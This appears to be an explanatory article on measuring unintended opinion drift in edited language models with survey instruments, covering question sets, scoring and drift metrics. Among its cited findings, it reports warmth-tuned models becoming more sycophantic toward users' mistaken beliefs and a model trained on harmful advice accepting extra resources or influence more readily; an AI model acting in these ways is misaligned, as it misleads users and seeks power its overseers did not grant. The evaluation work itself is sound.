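# Using public-opinion surveys to detect unintended opinion drift in edited language models

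## Why give an opinion poll to a language model that has just been edited?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then adjust it, often many times, to make it more useful, safer or more pleasant to talk to. Because the same network produces all of the model's answers, a change made for one purpose can affect other answers too. Researchers look for such side effects in the model's opinions with a tool from social science, the survey. They ask the model the same questions before and after the adjustment and compare the answers.

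Editing a model can have odd side effects. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained an open model on about a hundred examples of a single exchange, in which a user asks the model for its favourite sports team and it names one. Before training, the model rated its support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 5 out of 9. After training, it often gave 0, although the training examples contained no politics.

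### What counts as an edit

An edit is a deliberate change to a model's behaviour, and developers have three main ways of making one. The simplest is fine-tuning on examples. The developer collects prompts with the replies the model ought to give, then continues training until the model tends to produce similar replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this as learning fragment by fragment, since the training rewards the model for predicting each next piece of the sample reply.

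In preference training, people or another model compare whole replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the classic method, the developer uses these comparisons to train a separate model to predict how much people would like a given reply, then adjusts the language model so that its replies score well. The language model therefore learns what to avoid as well as what to imitate.

Activation steering changes a model's behavior while it runs, without changing the trained network. At each layer, the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. A researcher records these for replies that show a trait and for replies that suppress it, averages each group, and subtracts the second average from the first to get a direction, v. As the model writes, the researcher replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait, a negative α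 weakens it, and setting α to zero restores the original model.

Prompting a model with "You are a warm and accommodating person" will usually change its replies to suit, much as an edit can. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) notes that such an instruction modifies neither the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) nor its activations. Its effect lasts only while the text remains in the model's context.

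Studies often use prompts in place of edits because prompts take less effort, but this is risky. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), steering for extraversion changed which five of ten self-descriptions a model picked. When the prompt also described an extroverted character, steering had no observable effect at any strength. In *Editing Personality For Large Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to give models a personality on one topic while leaving their answers on other topics alone. On a small Llama model, a prompt disturbed answers on the other topics about thirty times as much as a trained edit did (23.8 against 0.8 on their scale), though the trained edit sometimes left the model unable to write fluently. A result obtained with a prompt is therefore weak evidence about an edit, and a persona left in the prompt during testing can hide the effect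 of an edit.

### A more agreeable model

Suppose a developer hears that its assistant is curt and edits it to be more agreeable. Agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits in psychology, covers warmth, consideration and readiness to cooperate. The developer then asks the new version about immigration, nuclear power and the death penalty to check whether the edit also changed the opinions it expresses.

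The target of an edit is the trait, value or behaviour that the developer set out to change. Here the target is agreeableness, which a statement such as "I sympathise with other people's feelings" tests directly. If the model's answer to that statement does not change, the edit has probably failed. Opinion drift is an unintended change in a model's answers to opinion questions after an edit. Nuclear power is a fairly clear case because agreeableness has no obvious bearing on it. If the model favoured nuclear power before the edit and opposes it afterwards, its opinion has drifted.

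Shifts in opinion on immigration and the death penalty are harder to classify as intended or unintended. A model that has learned to express sympathy may well express it for refugees and for prisoners awaiting execution, and one could count that as part of the intended trait. But it might equally express sympathy for the families of murder victims. *Compassionate liberals and polite conservatives* (2010) divided agreeableness in people into two aspects and found that compassion went with liberalism and politeness with conservatism, so the expected direction of the shift would depend on which aspect the developer had in mind. The distinction matters in practice because one set of steering directions that Lambert describes labels the agreeable end of the scale "compassionate", while a developer who fine-tunes on courteous customer-service replies is presumably training something closer to politeness.

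The associations between agreeableness and opinions in people are also small. *Personality, opinion strength, and social media use* (Cox, Cocks and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier studies in which agreeableness correlated with pro-environmental views at 0.15 in one case and not significantly in another. In the earlier studies it lists on immigration, agreeableness correlated at −0.13 with prejudice against immigrants but not significantly with pro-immigration attitudes. In the paper's own sample of 536 Australian psychology students, agreeableness correlated at 0.02 with views on climate change. Correlations across people do not translate directly into shifts within a model, but they give little support for explaining a large swing in a model's views on immigration as a natural result of a change in its agreeableness.

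Mao and colleagues could separate intended from unintended changes more clearly because each of their edits specified a topic as well as a trait. For example, an edit might aim to make the model sound neurotic about the band Coldplay while leaving its answers about everything else unchanged. An edit to a general trait isn't limited to a topic in this way. It therefore makes sense to sort the questions by whether the edit was meant to change their answers before looking at any results, and to report the contested ones separately. A developer who sorts them afterwards can always classify an embarrassing change as intended.

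### Who has reason to look

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models on real conversations in which they had rewritten the replies to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same. Across tests of general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user had stated a mistaken belief. Yet all but the smallest model did about as well as before on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could have released a warm model without noticing that it made more errors.

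Opinion drift could break public commitments that developers have made. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states at the outset that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. Anthropic trains its Claude models to have traits meant to keep them even-handed, and publishes assessments of their political bias. Drift could also cost developers government sales. Fortune (2025) reported on a US executive order of July 2025 that bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". A company that sells to the government would want to know before its customers do if making a model friendlier has also shifted its politics.

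Users are less likely to notice opinion drift. According to surveys cited in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton audit, between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on how the question is worded. In the audit, ChatGPT told participants whom to vote for in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant the audit found seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

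A slant of this sort can influence users' opinions. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that people who wrote with the help of a biased autocomplete moved towards its position. The issues included the death penalty, as Science News reported in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers biased the suggestions on purpose, so the experiments are evidence of how much an existing slant can matter, but not of how often editing a model produces one.

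### Comparing a model with itself

Ibrahim and colleagues could count errors because their questions had right answers. There is no agreed right answer to whether a country should build more nuclear power stations, but comparing the model's answers before and after the edit does not require one.

Researchers test the model with a battery, a fixed set of questions or statements called items. Most items are forced choice, meaning the model must pick one of the listed options, such as "strongly favour", "favour", "oppose" or "strongly oppose". The researchers run the battery on the original model, make the edit, run the battery again with the same wording and settings, and compare the answers item by item.

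Researchers who poll an edited model only need to establish whether its answers changed, not whose views they resemble. If a model starts out somewhat to the left of the average voter and ends up equally far to the right, its distance from that voter is the same as before, even though its answers have moved a long way. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) read their political scores only as shifts from each unsteered model, not as positions on a political map. Steering against hallucination, the invention of facts, shifted those scores by anything from 25% to the right to 28% to the left, depending on the model.

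Comparing a model's poll answers before and after an edit does not require assuming that the model believes anything. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) use "LM opinions" as shorthand in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which introduced the poll-based question set OpinionQA, but they state that they do not regard language models as having opinions of their own. Someone who finds it absurd that a machine could have views on capital punishment can still accept that a model picked "oppose" before the edit and "favour" after it.

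In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) rejects asking the edited model directly whether its views have changed, because the altered parameters would also produce its answer.

Comparing a model with itself also removes some errors. If a model picks the first option ten points too often both before and after the edit, subtracting one result from the other removes that error. Kaplan makes the same argument about an AI judge that scores answers: its blind spots cancel if they are the same both times, unless the change falls entirely inside them. The need for the bias to stay the same matters a good deal for the agreeable model. An edit that makes a model readier to say yes changes the bias itself, so it could raise agreement with both "immigration strengthens the country" and "immigration should fall", and subtraction would not remove that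 error.

A model may also answer the same question differently on two occasions by chance, with no edit in between. Kaplan's null test compares two samples from one unchanged model to measure how much apparent drift is noise. The Algorithms+Elections Project applied similar reasoning to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off, and counted a difference between settings as an effect only if it exceeded the difference between repeats.

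Even a clear change in a model's opinions doesn't show what caused it. The agreeable model's views on nuclear power might have moved because it became agreeable, or because any fine-tuning would have moved them. To separate these kinds of cause, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of their models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth was the cause. Terry also had a control, with one model trained on teams from the American South and another on teams from the coasts. Both shifted in much the same way, and neither moved clearly left or right, so the politics of the regions cannot explain the result. Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to voice opinions, whereas the original tended to deny having any.

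### Why a poll

With a forced-choice survey question, researchers can read off the probability that the model assigns to each option, so no judge has to interpret its answers. If "favour" falls from 62% before the edit to 48% after it, the change is 14 percentage points. Researchers could instead talk to the model about politics and read what it writes, but the Princeton audit did roughly that and needed two other AI models to rate the slant of every answer.

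Santurkar and colleagues also favor public opinion surveys because experts choose the topics and work hard to make the wording unambiguous, and because the topics range widely, in their case from science and politics to personal relationships. This breadth is probably the greatest advantage for detecting drift. Nobody knows beforehand which opinions an agreeableness edit will change, and researchers who make up a few questions themselves will tend to test whatever already looked suspicious.

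Surveys also come with human answers, which give a sense of scale. Santurkar and colleagues found that on most topics the models they tested agreed with the American public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. A researcher can likewise compare a shift after an edit with a gap between groups of people. Santurkar and colleagues call their question set a probe and warn against treating it as a score to maximise. The same advice applies to drift. Some drift may be harmless or even welcome, but the developer first needs to know about it.

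The features that make polls convenient also raise three doubts about the method. First, pollsters write questions about the controversies of their own country and time, so an edit may shift a model's opinions on a subject that no poll has covered. Second, the results may be contaminated by the model's earlier exposure to the questions. Well-known questionnaires and their typical answers circulate online, where training data comes from, and a model that has learned a stock answer on the death penalty might keep giving it while its other answers on crime and punishment shift. Third, forced-choice answers may not reflect ordinary use. People who ask an assistant about immigration seldom make it choose from four lettered options, and its choice may be a poor guide to what it would have written for them.

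## Which question sets are used, and how are they built?

Researchers who test an edited model for opinion drift usually borrow their questions from an opinion poll, an online political quiz or a psychologist's questionnaire about morality. Some use statements written by another language model. Most of these question sets were designed for other purposes. Their design determines which answers a model can give and how those answers are scored, and a reader who doesn't know both can easily misread a shift.

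### Questions from opinion polls

OpinionQA contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. Pew asked them of its American Trends Panel, a standing group of about 10,000 people whom it recruits by mail from randomly chosen US addresses. Pew tests new questions in focus groups and interviews, and often asks them without answer options first to learn which answers people give. One question is whether the United States should limit the number of Chinese students, with four options from strong support to strong opposition. Another is whether convicted criminals spend too much time in prison, too little or about the right amount.

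Santurkar and colleagues changed as little of Pew's wording as they could. Because a model receives each question on its own, they rewrote questions that referred back to an earlier one and dropped those whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer. They also split lists into separate questions, so that a question about what affects your happiness became one about money, another about exercise and so on. They kept questions about the respondent's own life, such as how many of the guns in your home you keep loaded and how far you trust your spouse with money. A language model has neither guns nor a spouse, so a change in its answers to these questions is weak evidence of a change in its opinions, and it would be better to exclude them before testing for drift.

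To score a model, Santurkar and colleagues show it a question with lettered options and record the probability it gives to each letter. They leave out the probability of the refusal option, rescale the others to add up to 1, and report refusals separately. An edit that makes a model more evasive can therefore leave its opinion score unchanged. They compare the model's probabilities with the answers of the American public, or of any of 60 groups, such as Democrats, widowed people or those aged 65 and over.

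The comparison accounts for the order of the options. On a question with four options, "a great deal" counts as 1 and "not at all" as 4. If the last option is a hedge such as "neither", it gets the average of the other numbers. The 1-Wasserstein distance W between two sets of answers is the least amount of shifting, in steps along this scale, that would turn one into the other. Agreement on a question with N options is 1 − W/(N − 1), and the overall score is the average across questions. If every American answered "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" would be one step away and score 0.67, while one that always answered "not at all" would be three steps away and score 0.

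OpinionQA covers only Americans. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set for comparing a model's answers with those of people in many countries. It has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an international research project on how people's values differ and change. In one item, respondents say how far they agree that men make better business executives than women. In another, they say whether employers should favour their own country's people over immigrants when jobs are scarce. Both items offer "don't know", and the one on immigrants also has a middle option.

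Durmus and colleagues score similarity to a country as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, averaged over the questions. This distance compares the model's probability for each option with the share of people who chose it, and ignores the order of the options. Moving all of a model's probability from "agree strongly" to "agree" therefore produces the same distance as moving it all to "disagree strongly". OpinionQA's measure would treat the first as a small change and the second as a large one. The same answers from an edited model can therefore give different estimates of how far it has moved, depending on the measure.

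On some questions, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested was far more one-sided than any country. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. Questions like this are poor at detecting small drift, because a model that is nearly certain of one option can lose much of its preference before the probabilities visibly change. Durmus and colleagues also caution that these surveys weren't designed for language models, which limits what the answers can establish.

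Some researchers use the World Values Survey directly. Its seventh wave has 290 items on religion, migration and many other themes, according to *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025). GlobalOpinionQA's higher count from the same wave presumably reflects a different way of splitting up the questions. In one group of items, respondents rate contested conduct, such as abortion, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). A ten-point scale can register changes too small to move a model from "agree" to "disagree". The European Social Survey, conducted across Europe every two years since 2002, has similar items, including an eleven-point scale on whether immigrants make the country a worse or a better place to live.

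A single wording may not be enough, however. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) found that PaLM, an early Google model, responded differently to the survey's question about religion when it asked how "unimportant" religion was instead of how "important". Johnson therefore turned each survey item into a set of paraphrases with fixed answer phrases. The method averages the model's probabilities for those phrases across the paraphrases, corrects for any phrase the model tends to give a high probability regardless of the question, and compares the result with human answers. This takes more work than asking each question once, but a change that appears across a whole set of paraphrases is less likely to result from the wording of one question.

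### Political orientation tests

Political quizzes give each respondent an overall political position, whereas a poll produces hundreds of separate answers. This probably explains much of the quizzes' appeal to people who study language models. The best known is the Political Compass Test, which has been online since 2001. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 papers that had used it on language models by February 2024.

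The test has 62 propositions on six topics: country and world (7), the economy (14), personal social values (18), wider society (12), religion (5) and sex (6). One proposition is that the rich pay too much tax, and another is that a one-party state has the advantage of avoiding arguments that hold up progress. Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each. There is no neutral option, so the test cannot score a model that presents the case for both sides without choosing one.

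The website turns the answers into two coordinates, each running from −10 to +10. The economic coordinate runs from left to right, and the social one from libertarian to authoritarian. The site's owners don't publish the scoring formula, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructed it from 372 randomly completed tests and the coordinates the site returned for them. The researchers fitted a weighted sum to 322 of the tests and used it to predict the coordinates of the other 50. The typical error was about 0.003 points, so the reconstruction is nearly exact.

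In this reconstruction, 18 propositions affect the economic coordinate, 43 affect the social one, and none affects both. The remaining proposition, on whether a free market needs restrictions to stop multinationals creating monopolies, affects neither. The researchers confirmed this by changing the answer on the website, which left both coordinates unchanged. All the other propositions affect a coordinate, so a model's views on astrology and abstract art help determine its political position. An earlier reconstruction by another group assigned 17 items to the economic axis and 45 to the social axis.

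On average, changing an answer from one extreme option to the other shifts the economic coordinate by 1.11 points for an economic item and the social coordinate by 0.47 points for a social item. Social items shift their coordinate less because both axes are 20 points long, but there are 43 social items and only 18 economic ones.

If the agreeable model strongly agreed before the edit that the rich pay too much tax and strongly disagreed afterwards, with every other answer unchanged, its economic coordinate would move left by roughly 1.1 points, more than a twentieth of the axis. The size of the shift depends on the item and ranges from 0.75 to 1.38 points. A complete reversal on the death penalty would move the social coordinate by only about half a point. A one-point move on the social axis therefore requires changes on at least two items, while a single changed answer can produce one on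 the economic axis. Two economic reversals in opposite directions would leave the coordinate almost unchanged.

Researchers get a smoother result when they use the model's answer probabilities instead of single answers. For example, moving 14 percentage points of probability from one extreme of an average economic item to the other shifts the coordinate by 0.14 × 1.11, or about 0.16 points.

The economic coordinate is also noisier than the social one. For a respondent who answers at random, *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis, which correspond to standard deviations of about 2.0 and 1.2 points. Random answers average out at the centre of the map. If an edit damaged a left-leaning model so badly that it answered at random, the model would tend to move towards the centre, and a researcher who saw only the coordinates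 might conclude that the edit had made it more moderate.

Several papers use the political coordinates test from the website IDRlabs. Röttger and colleagues point out that the site also hosts quizzes about taste in pets and drinks and about which Greek god the user resembles. They acknowledge criticism of the Political Compass Test's theoretical basis but consider many of the alternatives even weaker. 8 Values, another free online quiz, has a neutral option and places respondents on four axes instead of two.

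### Moral questionnaires

Moral foundations theory holds that people's moral judgements rest on several distinct kinds of intuition. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or MFQ-30, measures five of them: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It has six items for each, plus two to catch people who aren't paying attention. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant considerations, such as whether some people were treated differently from others, are to their judgements of right and wrong. In the second half, they rate their agreement with statements, for example that people should not do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed.

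Each answer scores 0 to 5 points, so each foundation's total ranges from 0 to 30. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity, according to the self-scoring form *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008). Liberals tend to score a little higher on care and fairness and much lower on the other three, and conservatives generally show the opposite pattern. If an edited model's care score rises while its loyalty, authority and purity scores fall, its moral profile has moved toward that of American liberals, although the questionnaire is not a political test. Some versions number the answers from 1 to 6, which gives totals from 6 to 36, so raw scores from different papers may not be comparable.

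In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues developed a successor, MFQ-2. They split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute). The two correlate weakly, averaging 0.21 across 19 countries. The team used answers from 25 populations to cut 116 candidate statements to 36, six for each foundation. They dropped the relevance ratings, which had made the scores less consistent. They also replaced the agree–disagree scale, which survey researchers had criticised, with a scale from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). Each foundation's score is the average of its six items. The items include the beliefs that the world would be better if everyone earned the same (equality) and that children should learn to be loyal to their country (loyalty).

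MFQ-2 scores need careful interpretation when an edit targets agreeableness. Atari and colleagues deliberately wrote many items about emotional reactions. In one care item, respondents rate how well they are described by a statement about feeling pain when they see someone ignore another person's needs. This is similar to the statement about sympathising with other people's feelings that would test the edit itself. A higher care score would therefore suggest that the edit had worked, and evidence of unintended drift would have to come mostly from the other foundations.

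Foundation scores make sense only if the items for each foundation belong together. Psychologists check this with factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. For example, someone who rates one loyalty item highly should tend to rate the others highly too. The results for MFQ-30 in people are mixed. Atari and colleagues report that five groups fit the answers better than one or two, but that the fit has repeatedly fallen below the usual thresholds. They also cite a British study, by Harper (2021) and a co-author, that failed to find the five groups and suggested that compassion and traditionalism might account for the answers. However, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* supports the five groups in data from 30 societies, using a shorter version of the questionnaire, though how strongly items were linked to their foundations varied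 between Western and other societies.

Part of the trouble is that people's answers evidently depend partly on the kind of question, as well as on the moral concern behind it. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed answers from 464,229 people and found that the theory fitted much better once they allowed for the difference between relevance ratings and agreement ratings. MFQ-2 has only one kind of question, and its six groups fitted the answers across the 19 countries. Purity remained a weak point, because 39.5% of the baseline levels for its items differed between countries, well above the accepted limit of 25%.

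It is harder to establish whether the structure holds for language models. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of 14 models on short moral scenarios, each labelled with a foundation. From these they derived a direction for each foundation, much as researchers derive a steering direction. When they tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled, the foundations were clearly separate. Yu and colleagues take this as support for the theory against the rival view that all moral judgement comes down to perceived harm.

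That is good evidence that models can tell one kind of moral concern from another, but it does not show that a model's answers to the six loyalty items will be consistent with one another. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work that found little variation and weak structure in models' moral responses.

Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, tested the questionnaire on six open models. Three failed the attention check. Some models' averages looked close to those of Norwegian respondents only because the models gave similar answers whatever the question. Of the three that passed, one passed 99% of the time with the scale in its usual order and 30% of the time with the numbers reversed, which suggests that it was responding to the digits rather than their meaning. Purity had the lowest average in the Norwegian sample. Two Qwen3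 models scored it about as high as care and fairness, or higher, although theory and the human data both group it with loyalty and authority. A third model, Gemma 4, kept the human ordering.

Andersen and Dichas could not run the factor analysis that psychologists use on people, because it requires many respondents and they had only one profile per model, with each item asked in a fresh conversation. Until someone shows whether the items vary together in models, it seems safer to treat a model's foundation score as a summary of six answers than as a measurement of something inside the model. If the loyalty score rises after an edit, the researcher should check whether all six items moved or only the one about loyalty to one's country.

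### Paired statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues wanted more political statements than the 62 in the Political Compass Test. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair in the resulting set, TwinViews-13k, has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. For example, one statement might claim that raising the minimum wage lifts workers out of poverty, and the other that it destroys jobs.

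The statements have no answer options because Fulay and colleagues meant them for reward models, which score replies in preference training and can assign a number to each statement. Political bias is the difference between the average rewards for the left-leaning and right-leaning statements, divided by the standard deviation. The researchers used this measure to test whether training for truthfulness also produces a political slant. They trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, with openly political material removed, and in 11 of 12 cases the models gave higher rewards to the left-leaning statements. On taxation, the right-leaning statements received higher rewards, so a single average can hide differences between topics.

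To use the pairs on an ordinary chat model, a researcher has to add a question. The researcher can ask how far the model agrees with each statement separately and subtract one answer from the other. This helps with the agreeable model, since a greater readiness to say yes should raise both answers and largely cancel out. The researcher can also ask the model to choose between the statements, ideally in both orders, because some models favour whichever comes first. Neither method removes biases from the statements themselves, which were written by a language model. Fulay and colleagues checked the statements for quality, but they warn that the model and its instructions may have introduced biases. They also acknowledge that the set is based on a Western, and especially American, view of what counts as political.

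The instruments compare as follows.

| Instrument | Items | Answer options | Score | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 1,498, from Pew polls of Americans | A few per item, often with a refusal option | Agreement with the US public or any of 60 groups, 0 to 1 | To find whose opinions in the US a model's answers resemble |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 2,556, from Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey | Vary by item, some with "don't know" | Similarity to each country's answers, 0 to 1 | To make the same comparison across countries |
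| World Values Survey, wave 7 | 290 | Vary by item, up to ten points | No single score | To track people's values across countries and over time |
| Political Compass Test | 62 | Four, none neutral | Two coordinates, −10 to +10 | To place people on a political map |
| MFQ-30 | 30, plus two attention checks | Six | Total for each of five foundations, 0 to 30 | To measure people's moral concerns |
| MFQ-2 | 36 | Five | Average for each of six foundations, 1 to 5 | To measure moral concerns across cultures |
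| TwinViews-13k | 13,855 pairs, by GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | Gap between average rewards for left and right | To test reward models for political bias |

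## How do two sets of answers become a measure of drift?

To measure drift from a model's survey answers before and after an edit, a researcher has to express each answer as probabilities, calculate how far each item moved, and combine the results. The last step matters most, because one reasonable way of combining the same changes can give no drift while another gives a lot.

### From answers to probabilities

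As with OpinionQA, the researcher starts from the probability that the model gives to each lettered option. Software usually returns these probabilities as logarithms. If ℓᵢ is the logarithm for option i, its share among the N options is

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / (exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂) + … + exp(ℓ_N))

The division makes the shares add up to 1, which the raw probabilities do not, because the model always gives some probability to other text. But it also hides the options' total probability. Suppose "favour" and "oppose" have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 before an edit and 0.06 and 0.03 after it. Their shares are two-thirds and one-third both times, even though the edited model would nearly always write something else. Santurkar and colleagues checked this total for the models they tested and found that it generally averaged at least 30%. Recording it before and after an edit is worthwhile because a sharp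 fall means more non-response.

Some companies provide probabilities for only the most likely continuations, or none at all. Researchers then have to ask each question repeatedly and count the answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) drew 500 answers per question and marked any that matched no option as invalid. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) collected five free-text answers to each question. It used another model, GPT-4o, to estimate the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and then averaged the estimates.

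Repeated sampling is also the usual approach for a model that reasons in writing before it answers, because the probability of each letter then depends on what the model has just written. Both runs have to use the same reasoning setting, because it can greatly change the results. Kaplan trained one copy of a model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and another on sound advice. The first copy declined offers of extra resources or influence less often than the second, by about 1 percentage point with reasoning switched on and by 30 points with it switched off.

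Sampling adds random error, which falls as the number of answers grows. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a test with answers marked right or wrong and questions spread evenly from very easy to very hard. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and repetition can cut it by at most two-thirds. Reading the model's answer probabilities directly gives the full two-thirds reduction without repeated sampling.

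Miller advises against making answers steadier by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its most likely answer. If its probability of answering "favour" fell from 95% to 55%, the answer would not change, while a fall from 51% to 49% would look like a complete reversal.

### How far one item moved

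Suppose the agreeable model rates the statement "Immigration should fall" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the following probabilities. The cumulative columns give the probability of each answer or a lower one.

| Answer | Before | After | Cumulative before | Cumulative after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
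| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

For ordered options like these, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the differences in the last column, ignoring their signs. If Fₖ is the cumulative probability at answer k before the edit and Gₖ is the same figure afterwards, then

W = |F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + … + |F_(N−1) − G_(N−1)|

Each difference is the net amount of probability that has to move between one answer and the next, and each such move counts as one step. Here the differences add up to 0.4 steps. The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is four steps, so the model's answer has moved 0.4/4, or 0.1, of the largest possible distance.

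The mean answer also rises by 0.4, from 3.0 to 3.4. It matches the Wasserstein distance because all the probability that moved went up the scale. If the edit had instead made the answers more polarised, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.3, the Wasserstein distance would have been 0.8, or 0.2 after dividing by four. The mean would have stayed at 3.0, so a researcher who recorded only the mean would have missed this larger change.

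The formula needs a slight adjustment when the options are not evenly spaced, as when OpinionQA assigns a number in the middle of the scale to a "neither" option that is listed last. The researcher sorts the options by number, multiplies each difference by the distance to the next option, adds the results, and divides the sum by the full range of the scale.

Some items have options with no natural order, such as a question about which of five problems the government should tackle first. Here a researcher can use the Jensen–Shannon distance, the measure that Durmus and colleagues used to compare a model with whole countries. Call the probabilities before the edit P, those after it Q, and the average of the two M. The distance is

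JS = √(½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ))

The distance is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. An option with zero probability adds nothing to its sum. If the five probabilities in the table belonged to the five problems, the distance would be about 0.19.

The Jensen–Shannon distance is especially sensitive to changes in options that start with almost no probability. On a two-option item, a rise from 0% to 1% gives a distance of 0.07, while a rise from 50% to 51% gives less than 0.01. This sensitivity helps detect the first small shifts away from an answer that had nearly all the probability, but it also gives weight to tiny probabilities that may mean very little.

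Total variation, a simpler alternative, is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. For the figures in the table it is 0.2, so a fifth of the probability moved to a different option. Williams and colleagues use total variation for unordered items and the rescaled Wasserstein distance for ordered ones, then average across items. This seems better than combining Wasserstein with Jensen–Shannon, because total variation and Wasserstein both rise in direct proportion to the probability moved.

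### When changes cancel out

The second item is "Taxes on high earners should fall". Before the edit, the model's probabilities are the same as on immigration. After the edit, they are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean falls from 3.0 to 2.6, and the rescaled Wasserstein distance is again 0.1. Agreement with either statement is usually a right-leaning answer, so the model has moved right on immigration and left on taxes.

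A signed lean score takes account of direction. Let dᵢ be the change in the mean answer to item i, divided by the length of its scale. Let σᵢ be +1 if higher answers lean right and −1 if they lean left. Across n items,

change in lean = (σ₁d₁ + σ₂d₂ + … + σₙdₙ) / n

For these two items, the change in lean is (0.1 − 0.1)/2, or zero. Item movement ignores direction, so it is 0.1 for each item and on average. If the model had moved right on both, the change in lean would also have been 0.1. The change in lean cannot exceed the average item movement, and a wide gap between them usually means that opinions have moved in opposite directions.

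Many published scores are signed, such as the Political Compass coordinates. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses answers to 46 policy questions to place models and groups of voters on a scale from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) codes answers as +1 for "in favour" or "rather in favour", 0 for neutral, and −1 for "against" or "rather against". It then reverses the sign for right-leaning policies and averages the results for each issue, so that a higher score means further left. With this coding, a model's scores would not change if it went from "in favour" to "rather in favour" on every policy.

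A signed lean score is the right measure for a developer who has promised that a model will not favour either side, because it shows whether the edit pushed the model in one political direction overall. Item movement suits the broader question of whether an agreeableness edit changed the model's opinions in any direction.

Bhatia and colleagues report a case in which opposite changes nearly cancelled. They define "drift magnitude" as the change in the average probability of each stance on a topic (support, neutrality or opposition). After one form of preference training, support on abortion rose by 7 percentage points and opposition by 6, while neutrality fell by 13. Subtracting opposition from support would give a shift of one point, even though the model had become more likely to take a side.

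Random errors inflate item movement. They tend to cancel across items in a signed score, but they accumulate in item movement because a distance is never negative. Suppose an unedited model answers "yes" to a question exactly half the time. If a researcher samples 30 answers on each of two occasions, the two shares of "yes" will differ by about 10 percentage points on average. With 500 answers each time, the average difference is about 2.5 points. Reading the model's answer probabilities directly, instead of sampling answers, largely avoids this problem.

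Siu and colleagues summarise side effects with a root-mean-square change, which they call entanglement. If y is the score on a benchmark before steering and y′ is the score afterwards, then for K benchmarks outside the target

entanglement = √(((y′₁ − y₁)² + (y′₂ − y₂)² + … + (y′_K − y_K)²) / K)

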